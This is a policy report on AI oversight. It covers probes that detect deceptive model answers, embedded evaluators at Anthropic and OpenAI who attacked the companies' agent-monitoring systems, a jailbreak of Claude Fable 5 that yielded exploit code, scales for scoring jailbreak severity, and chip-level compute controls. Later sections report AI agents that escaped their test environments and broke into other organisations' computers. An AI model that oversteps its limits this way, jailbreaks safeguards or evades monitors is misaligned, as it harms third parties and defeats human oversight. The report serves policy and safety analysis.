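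Seth and Sankarapu tested how much this matters by recoding the five most debatable amber rows. Even with all five moved towards green, 17 of the 21 instruments had a gap for at least one kind of claim. The overall finding is therefore more reliable than any single colour rating, but it depends on reading the rules as requiring proof that hidden aims are absent. SB 53 mostly requires a company to describe its assessment of catastrophic risk, which it can do honestly while admitting that it can't rule out hidden aims. Seth and Sankarapu would like laws to state this distinction explicitly, so that nobody mistakes a test report for proof.

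They also want testers to look inside models, for example with a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal computations. They cite research in which these probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers with a false-positive rate of 1%. In another experiment, several teams searched for an aim that researchers had planted in a model. The teams with tools for examining the model's internals did markedly better than one that had no access to its data.

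Their proposed pilot would combine a probe with two other kinds of internal evidence. An independent checker would try to reproduce the company's results inside a secure computing environment, where the weights stay sealed, and would publish the outcome even if the check failed. They expect a simpler version to work for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but they don't expect the full version to be feasible yet for those with 405 billion or more. The most capable models are probably in the larger group, though companies rarely publish model sizes.

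The objection Seth and Sankarapu take most seriously is that their proposal might replace one kind of weak evidence with another. A probe may react to something that accompanies deception in the test examples rather than to deception itself, and a company could train its model to pass the probe. Requiring three kinds of evidence to agree makes both problems less likely, but nobody has yet shown that it prevents them.

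### Evaluators inside the companies

Since that paper appeared, some outside testers have gained much deeper access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and internal tools. Their access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors in the largest banks.

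METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has two lower tiers. Evaluators in the bottom tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier learn more and can publish without approval.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. Goodfire specialises in interpreting models' internal computations, so its work could be a step towards the evidence Seth and Sankarapu want, if its scope allows.

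METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gives the terms of the early 2026 exercise. The right to publish has changed quickly compared with METR's earlier work.

| Arrangement | What the company can do to the published result |
|---|---|
| METR's exercise with several companies, early 2026 | Withdraw partway through, or redact anything not already public |
| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic, published in November 2026 | Redact anything not already public |
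| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, since October 2026 | Redact only narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model design |
| OpenAI's four assessors, since November 2026 | Redact confidential information and ask for delays |

In the two arrangements with Anthropic, METR is allowed to reveal that the company removed something. The embedded team can also say whether it thinks the removal was justified. This gives the company a reason to remove little, because a public complaint from METR could do more damage than the removed text would have.

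This kind of access can reveal faults that nobody could find from outside. METR's *Updates* list two exercises in 2026 in which testers spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. Before then, outsiders had to rely on each company's claim that its monitoring worked. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises.

### What METR found in November 2026

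Two METR reports of 5 November show what happened to a real safety claim. Anthropic's framework sets a threshold at the point where AI lets the company make two years of research progress in one. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), Anthropic plans by then to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all activity in its AI development.

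In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it hid how close the company was to its own threshold.

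METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but also found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In May, METR (2026) had judged that Anthropic's previous report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small survey of staff.

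The second November report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), measured the speed directly. Over 11 weeks, METR studied scores of unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 key staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the factor could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research.

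The evidence that AI progress has roughly doubled in speed is stronger than the evidence that AI caused the speedup. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's main estimate that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. AI's role is harder to establish, partly because staff are poor judges of it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the strongest internal model believed it made them about 12 times as productive, far more than the measured gain in progress.

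METR also saw no major obstacle to the pace rising further in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, because its view of the obstacles had changed several times as it received more detailed information. This is a good argument for deep access, since an auditor who had stopped after the first batch of documents would have reached a different conclusion.

Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk freely and describe in general terms what was missing. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said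 the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

His second reason is serious, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research could increase the danger METR was trying to measure. It is also convenient, because the same details are valuable to competitors. An outsider can't tell how many of the redactions each reason explains.

The study began before the embedded programme and is separate from it, so its broad redaction rights don't show how the new, narrower ones will work. Even the narrower rights cover some details of model design, which may contain the most important evidence about a future speed-up.

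On 10 November, five days after METR's reports, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The outside check may have hastened the announcement, although McCandlish had already promised an analysis of the company's position.

### What embedded evaluators still cannot do

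Embedded evaluators depend on the company's cooperation. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive from METR's study. After its 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage, METR acknowledged that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game them. Working inside the company should make deception harder, since staff can mention things that managers left out. But no law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to continue these arrangements, and the companies with the weakest safeguards in FAR.AI's tests have announced nothing comparable. The auditors under the White House accord could have much less access than embedded evaluators.

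Giving more people access also gives thieves more targets. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A similar theft from an evaluator with employee-level access could be far more serious, so a rule that requires such access would also have to require strong security from evaluators.

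Timing is also a problem, because duties that begin with a release don't apply to a model that a company uses only internally. The models behind much of Anthropic's speed-up were unreleased, and the company finished training three of them between July and October. SB 53 does require large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before release is not enough, because a model can be dangerous while it is still inside the company.

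A regulator could resolve much of the conflict over redactions by reading the full report. McCandlish's reasons for not publishing the evidence apply much less to showing it to officials who must keep it secret. The EU's code already works roughly this way, since the AI Office receives a fuller report than the public does. In the United States, thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the unredacted version. Either route would let officials outside METR and Anthropic judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion, provided they have the expertise to understand it and can keep it from being stolen.

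## What should happen when a safeguard fails?

A safeguard that held up in testing can fail within days of release. Someone then has to judge how serious the failure is and decide whether to repair the model while people keep using it, restrict it, or withdraw it. In June 2026 the US government had to make that decision about two of Anthropic's models.

### The June 2026 episode

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also released Claude Mythos 5, the less guarded version of the same model, to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before launch. The US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards, and Anthropic stated that nobody had found a universal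 jailbreak.

But the safeguards had already shown some weaknesses. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes that Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5 described a jailbreak by the UK institute. The institute's testers developed the jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

Soon after the release, US officials learned that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and written code showing how to exploit one of them. CNAS adds that researchers at several other companies had reportedly jailbroken the model too.

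At 5:21 pm in Washington on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models, inside or outside the United States. The US had never used these powers to restrict an AI model before. As CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, the order did not require a general shutdown. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so the company switched off both models for everyone. Its other models kept running.

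The two models came back in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, which MeriTalk describes as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Glasswing's other partners, including the foreign ones, waited longer for Mythos 5.

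Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, which Anthropic trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and those requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic published no figure for the extra false positives, although they probably affect far more people than the blocked attacks do.

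### Two accounts of the same report

The government worried that the public could now get abilities meant only for vetted partners. Gold, in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that officials believed a trusted partner had found a way to get Mythos-level capabilities out of Fable 5. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. If officials were right, any criminal with a subscription had access to that level of ability. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

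Anthropic objected that the order gave no details of the concern and that the government had supplied only verbal evidence. It then gave other models the tasks from Amazon's report. Many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work, which Fable 5 blocked because of its wide safety margin.

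Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion. Its test is easy to repeat, because anyone with the Amazon report can give the same tasks to the same weaker models. But the result shows only that Amazon's examples needed no special ability. Somebody would have to try the technique on harder problems to find out whether it could unlock more. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, and that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the end of the controls, he said his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The statement that Gold quotes leaves open whether the original alarm was justified.

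Outsiders criticised both sides. In *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, Techzine calls the jailbreak minor at most and the American response outsized, though it admits knowing very little about the specifics. It also accuses Anthropic of using the episode to write rules for the whole industry. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, raise a more general problem with letting a company judge its own failures. A company that boasts of its resistance to attack has a reason to understate a jailbreak's severity, because admitting that it is serious would be embarrassing. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers, so he has seen these disputes up close and also has a professional stake in outside testing.

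Anthropic's broader objection was that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no company could release a new model. There is a mathematical reason to take this seriously. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof, published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. The proof doesn't show how hard the remaining jailbreaks are to find or how much damage they can do, and a sensible response depends on both.

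### Why the response fitted the problem badly

When Amazon's report reached Washington, there was no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak was. Officials and Anthropic could both call the finding a jailbreak while one side meant a leaked cyber-weapon and the other a nuisance. There was no public standard for judging the safeguards either. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the government still had not released the framework under which it previews new models.

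Officials had no measure of severity, so they also had no scale of responses to match it. They used export controls, which exist to keep technology from foreigners, but the fault had little to do with nationality. If Anthropic had been able to apply the order exactly, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5, while a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could not have used it to test a fix. The order also covered Mythos 5, although somebody who already has that less guarded version doesn't need a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

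The order then depended on users' nationality, which the system did not record. A classifier reads requests, and an account may include an email address, a payment card and a rough location, but none of these establishes nationality. Anthropic said that Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people. A nationality check that was right 99% of the time would misjudge a million people out of every 100 million, and the order allowed no exceptions. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality.

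An order is much easier to carry out if it refers to something the company can already see, such as the subject of a request, an account without a verified identity, or a list of named organisations. For example, in the partial return of Mythos 5 on 26 June, the government approved a set of organisations and Anthropic switched the model on for them.

The officials had to decide before anybody had finished testing. If the technique had given the public Mythos-level abilities, leaving Fable 5 available for two weeks while experts argued could have done more damage than the shutdown. Even then, a faster test and a narrower order would have helped.

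### Scoring a jailbreak

After the episode, Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Anthropic published an early version in July, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Testers score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores:

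- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that are already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum rating, which people can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak can't be fixed soon, gets worse when combined with another, or can produce a single output that is dangerous enough by itself.

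In November the Frontier Model Forum, whose founders include Anthropic and OpenAI, proposed a similar scale for the whole industry. The scale scores each criterion from 0 to 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then. CNAS had suggested four measures in June. The proposals differ mainly in the third row of this table.

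| What the score measures | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| New abilities for the attacker | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| Range of tasks | Breadth | Capability scope | Universality |
| Practical use | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | Depth: whether it works in one exchange, a long conversation or an extended agent task |
| Spread | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion |

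These scales are modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. A CVSS base score describes the flaw itself, whereas a jailbreak score describes what the attacker gains from the model beyond what other tools offer. IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* gives a CVSS score of 10 for Log4Shell, a flaw that lets attackers run almost any code they like on an affected system. Anthropic's draft describes a hypothetical jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, and rates this as severe. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the score is zero because every security scanner already detects it.

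Capability gain is therefore the most important score and also the hardest to agree on. One way to measure it is to give the same set of difficult tasks to three systems:

capability gain = (*J* − *B*) / (*M* − *B*)

where *J* is the number of tasks that the jailbroken model completes, *B* is the number that the best widely available alternative completes, and *M* is the number that the model completes with its safeguards switched off. A result of 0 means that the jailbreak adds nothing, and a result of 1 means that it makes the safeguards useless. This matches the two ends of the forum's scale.

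Suppose a researcher finds a way to make a chatbot write exploits for online shops. On 100 test tasks, the jailbroken chatbot completes 68, the best free model 40, and the chatbot without safeguards 80. The gain over the free model is 28/40, or 70%, which might earn 2 points out of 3. The technique works on several shop programs but not for other kinds of attack, so its scope scores 1. A user with modest skills can make it work after several tries, so ease of deployment scores 2. The researcher needed weeks of costly computing to find it and has told only the developer, so ease of discovery scores 0.

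| Criterion (0 to 3) | When the researcher reports it | After somebody posts it online | After a free model catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Capability scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of deployment | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of discovery | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 5 of 12 | 8 of 12 | Not rated as a serious jailbreak |

The total rises from 5 to 8 overnight, although the chatbot hasn't changed. A developer that plans its repair around the first score may therefore run out of time. In the last column, the zero for capability gain overrides the other scores because the jailbreak no longer adds to what an attacker can do.

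A scale like this would have reduced the June dispute to one measurement. If Anthropic was right, *J* was about equal to *B* and the capability gain was about zero, whereas if the government was right, *J* was close to *M*. A test on harder tasks could have shown which was right, perhaps within days. CNAS recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency run such tests routinely, reproducing each reported jailbreak and trying it on models from across the industry.

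However, the moving baseline can leave companies with no urgent reason to fix a weakness they share. If five companies each release a model that people can jailbreak to write the same exploit, each can point to the other four and give its own jailbreak a capability gain of zero, even though attackers are better off than before. The forum warns that a jailbreak with a score of zero can still be harmful and that companies should still deal with it in the usual way. A regulator could also compare models with what was available a year earlier, to see whether attackers had gained capability across the industry as a whole.

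Resilient Cyber argues that organisations relied too heavily on CVSS scores, which don't show whether anyone is attacking a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed. It cites research in which choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and uses a broader decision method. Another system forecasts the probability that attackers will use a flaw within 30 days, and can give organisations the same protection with about an eighth of the repair work.

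Jailbreak scores leave out context in a similar way. The same technique is far more dangerous in an agent with access to a company's servers than in a shop's customer service chatbot. Resilient Cyber also argues that companies should not own the scale that rates their models, and prefers an owner such as OWASP, a nonprofit for software security. Its author is a founding member of OWASP's AI scoring project, so he isn't neutral on this.

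### Who has to hear about a failure

Somebody outside the company often finds the failure first, as Amazon did, but an independent researcher may have nobody to tell. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, and that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude them from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

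Where programmes exist, researchers usually have to sign agreements not to discuss their findings, even after the company has fixed the model. These agreements may also stop them from warning another developer whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks, set up after the June episode, doesn't require such an agreement. Anyone can report to it, publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. The channel doesn't pay for reports, and it doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons.

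Members of the Frontier Model Forum have had their own agreement to share information about jailbreaks and other weaknesses since March 2025, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want an independent clearinghouse. It would receive reports, grade them on one scale, and tell every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time. Researchers could publish their findings after developers had a limited time to make repairs. Software security has had a similar body, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988.

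The law mostly deals with what a developer must tell the government. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. In June, the order came three days after the release of Fable 5. If Anthropic had learned of a reportable failure on the day of release, New York's deadline, had it been in force, would have fallen on the day of the order, and California's ordinary deadline 12 days later.

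A company rarely understands a failure within three days, so a report due that soon will have many gaps. A longer deadline allows a better report, but possibly too late to prevent harm. The company can address both problems by sending a brief warning quickly and a full explanation later.

The more important limit is what counts as an incident. California's definition mostly concerns harm that has already happened, such as deaths or injuries after somebody steals a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model. It also covers a model that, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It does not cover a researcher who gets past a safeguard and hurts nobody, so the Amazon report probably would not have triggered a duty to report, even if the government had been right about its severity. A severity scale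 could fill this gap. For example, a law could require notice within 72 hours of any jailbreak above a certain level, even if nobody had used it to do harm.

### What the European Union can do

The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and they escalate roughly in the order below. It can ask a company for documents and information, and evaluate the model if these are not enough. It can hold a structured dialogue with the company and make its commitments binding. If an evaluation raises serious and well-founded concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's availability, or require the company to withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, the same ceiling as for unmarked AI content.

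This is closer to a graded response than anything the US government had in June. It could be slow, though, and it covers only the European market. The Commission would also face Washington's problem if it wrote a restriction that a company could not carry out. Restricting a model by country is easier than restricting it by nationality, but people can disguise their location.

The first large test of these powers concerns a different kind of failure. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and broke into other organisations' computers. According to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026), both companies told the Commission before telling the public, and officials said they might follow up more formally.

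The Commission later sent both companies requests for information, and they replied on 24 November. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European companies, and how the two developers had changed their risk assessments. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

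The AI Act exempts research and development done before a product reaches the market, which could protect the companies because their agents were still in tests. But the Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks, including those that come from developing the models. Bloomberg's sources think the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to meet that duty. If the exemption did protect the companies, the EU could punish a developer whose released model broke into a hospital but not one whose test agent did the same.

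### The American investigation

The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed on 30 September that its investigation of AI companies includes OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The agency has no AI statute to enforce, so it relies on consumer protection law. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* cites a person with knowledge of the inquiry as saying that the agency will probably look at harm from rogue AI systems. The agency plans to formally demand information and seek testimony from senior executives.

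The agency's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that AI companies should be liable for harm from their products. He prefers to treat AI as a tool, and argues that when a tool does what somebody told it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. This view works well for misuse, where a person gave the instruction, but is less helpful for the summer's incidents, in which the agents went beyond their instructions. In those cases the agency would have to examine whether the developer took reasonable care, for example in sealing off the test environment.

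Investigations can establish what happened and lead to penalties for a careless company, but they are too slow to contain a failure. After about five months, the European inquiry was only nearing a formal opening, while Anthropic restored Fable 5 in less than three weeks.

### From repair to withdrawal

Containing a failure means choosing among responses that differ in how much harm they prevent and how many honest users they affect.

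| Response | What it can stop | Who pays for it | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the safeguard while the model stays available | The known technique, once the repair is ready | Users with harmless requests that look similar | Little capability gain, or few people know the technique |
| Close accounts that use the technique | Attackers whom monitoring has spotted | Honest testers who lose their accounts | The technique is still rare |
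| Send one subject to a weaker model | Much of the misuse in that subject | Honest users in that field | Severity is still uncertain, or the danger is in one field |
| Limit the model to verified users | Most anonymous attackers | People who can't or won't prove who they are | A large gain across many tasks |
| Withdraw the model | All use through the company | Everybody, including defenders | A severe and widely known jailbreak with no quick repair |

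A restriction is worthwhile as long as the harm it prevents each day is greater than the benefit it takes away. Suppose 100 million people use a model and each would lose 10 cents of benefit a day without it. Withdrawing it would then cost $10 million a day. Suppose also a newly reported jailbreak has a 5% chance of being severe, in which case it would add $100 million of expected harm a day. The expected harm is then $5 million a day, so withdrawal costs twice as much as it saves.

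If security questions make up 2% of the model's use, sending them all to a weaker model costs only about $200,000 a day. Some attackers would disguise their questions, so this might stop only half of the harm, but it would still prevent $2.5 million in harm a day. Meanwhile, testers can measure the capability gain. If they find none, the company lifts the restriction. If the jailbreak turns out to be severe, the remaining harm is $50 million a day and withdrawal becomes the better choice.

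The real figures would be much less certain, but the order of steps doesn't depend on them. A mildly disruptive restriction allows time for a test, and the result determines whether a more disruptive one is justified. In June, the most drastic response came before the testing.

Repair also needs preparation. Anthropic keeps the data of Fable 5's customers for 30 days, which lets it look back for people who used a jailbreak before the company knew about it. It has also promised to have a team watch its main reporting channels around the clock, and says it will start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class. These promises depend on Anthropic's own judgment of severity, so they would be stronger if somebody else could trigger them.

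CNAS adds that governments can respond without changing the model. If a jailbreak makes a new kind of cyberattack possible, they can help the likely targets strengthen their defences while the developer works on a repair. Responses of this kind are the main option left for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A regulator who wants to keep such a model out of use has to act before its release.

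## Can rules be enforced through chips and data centres?

A developer needs thousands of specialised chips to train a frontier model, so a regulator who controls the chips can act long before release. Chips are also easier to control than data or algorithms. They are physical objects, so officials can count them and estimate how much arithmetic they do. A large cluster is hard to hide because it draws so much electricity. Very few factories can make the chips. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), fewer than two dozen could make fairly advanced chips in 2023. For the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan had only two competitors, Samsung and Intel.

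The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but a licence to sell a chip doesn't show where the chip goes after the sale. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men smuggled servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial numbers, while one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

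Hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions in a chip or data centre that report, prove or limit how people use computing power. They could let inspectors rely on the chip itself instead of its label.

### Checking where a chip is

A location check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its manufacturer stored inside it, and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the random number stops anyone from preparing the reply in advance. Light in a glass fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so

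greatest possible distance = 200 km × round trip in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a landmark server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested whether reply times can locate rented chips. One chip replied to the nearest measuring point in 0.79 milliseconds, which put it within 79 km of that point. Measurements from 168 points placed the chip within 44 km of the data centre the provider had named and ruled out all 11 false locations. In a test with more distant measuring points, the tightest distance limit was 3,168 km, and the check could not rule out Reykjavik for a chip supposedly in Sofia.

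A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one doesn't show where it is, because the operator can add delay. A rule therefore has to treat a slow or missing reply as a failed check and require the owner to explain it.

A smuggler could also exploit the time limit. Honest replies vary in speed, so the regulator has to set the limit above the slowest ones, and each spare millisecond leaves time for about 100 km of extra cable. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a 5G radio in the same package as the chip, so that replies bypass the owner's computers and vary less. In simulations, honest replies varied by 2.6 milliseconds, enough for about 260 km of extra cable, and the check rejected every reply relayed from 300 km away. With ordinary 5G, it rejected every relayed reply only from 2,000 km. Nobody has built the device, and it would need a mobile operator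 to run a 5G cell at every approved site.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) identifies key theft as the main security problem, since any chip with a stolen key could be passed off as the original.

Location checks reveal little about the chip owner's business. They usually show only which country the chip is in, though a nearby landmark can locate it much more precisely. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip that measures its distance from landmarks and reports only that it is in an allowed area.

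This is the closest of the three mechanisms to wide use. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost chip makers under $1 million to develop and that a network of landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The check works only once a chip is installed and connected, so it can't track chips while they are being shipped. A registry would partly fill that gap, because officials could investigate any chip that had not reported within, say, 90 days of its sale.

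### Checking what a chip is running

A signed report, or attestation, relies on the same secret key. When the chip starts up, it checks that its built-in software carries the manufacturer's signature. It then computes a short fingerprint of that software and its settings, and signs the fingerprint together with a random number from the inspector. The inspector compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions. A match proves that a genuine chip is running unaltered built-in software, but it doesn't show what the owner is using the chip for, such as forecasting the weather or training a model to design viruses.

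To learn that, the inspector needs a fingerprint of the owner's program too. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, where even the owner can't alter it unnoticed. A developer could use one to prove that a safety test produced a certain result, or that a chatbot ran with its classifier, without handing over the model's weights. According to Ansari, the version on Nvidia's H100 chip doesn't yet support work spread over several chips, so it can't be used for large training runs.

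Another approach is to check the training afterwards. The developer regularly saves the model's weights, and an inspector repeats the training for a random sample of the intervals between saved copies. If the results match, the developer's record is probably accurate. If a developer falsified 100 of a run's 1,000 intervals, repeating 29 would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one false interval and would take about 3% of the run's computation. But an accurate record of one training run doesn't rule out a secret run elsewhere, and Ansari notes that researchers have not yet proved such protocols secure.

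A basic report reveals only the chip's identity and software version. A report on the owner's program could reveal trade secrets. A fingerprint of the program hides its contents, but it is useful to the inspector only if someone trustworthy has read the program.

Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service, already includes basic reports for Nvidia's two newest generations of data-centre chip, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Reports that could support a rule on large training runs still need research.

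### Chips that need a renewable licence

A chip could also be designed to stop working unless someone keeps renewing its licence. The digitally signed licence would allow a certain amount of computing, and the chip would count down the remaining operations as it works. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would use up a licence for 2.6 × 10²¹ operations in about 30 days. If smugglers moved it to a forbidden country and the issuer refused a new licence, it would stop within a month. In one proposal that Ansari describes, an unlicensed chip would slow to 1% of its normal speed instead.

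One design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip to make the lock hard to remove. Each block can stop a piece of essential circuitry. With 40,000 transistors per block, 10,000 blocks would use 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per block is too few once designers add defences against physical attacks.

Such a lock must also tolerate failed checks by honest chips. Rajaraman and colleagues set their time limit so that honest chips fail one location check in 1,000. A chip checked every minute would fail more than once a day on average, and under an earlier design a single failure would have erased its key. They propose giving the chip a short "lease" after every successful check instead, so a failure only pauses it until the next success. The regulator would investigate a chip that fails nine or more of its last 1,000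 checks, which would happen to an honest chip about once in a million such periods if failures are independent.

A licence proves that the chip has the issuer's permission and has done no more than the licensed amount of computing, but it doesn't show what the computing was for. The issuer can tell how hard the chip is working from how often the licence needs renewal. The issuer can also switch the chip off, though *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) mentions a variant in which it can see the chip's activity but has no veto.

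No such chips are on sale for AI work, although Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock. Ansari cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and another four years to spread them widely.

### Two feasibility studies

Ansari's April 2026 study rates the readiness of 20 proposals, including these. Seven monitor the use of computing power, six verify claims about it and seven enforce limits.

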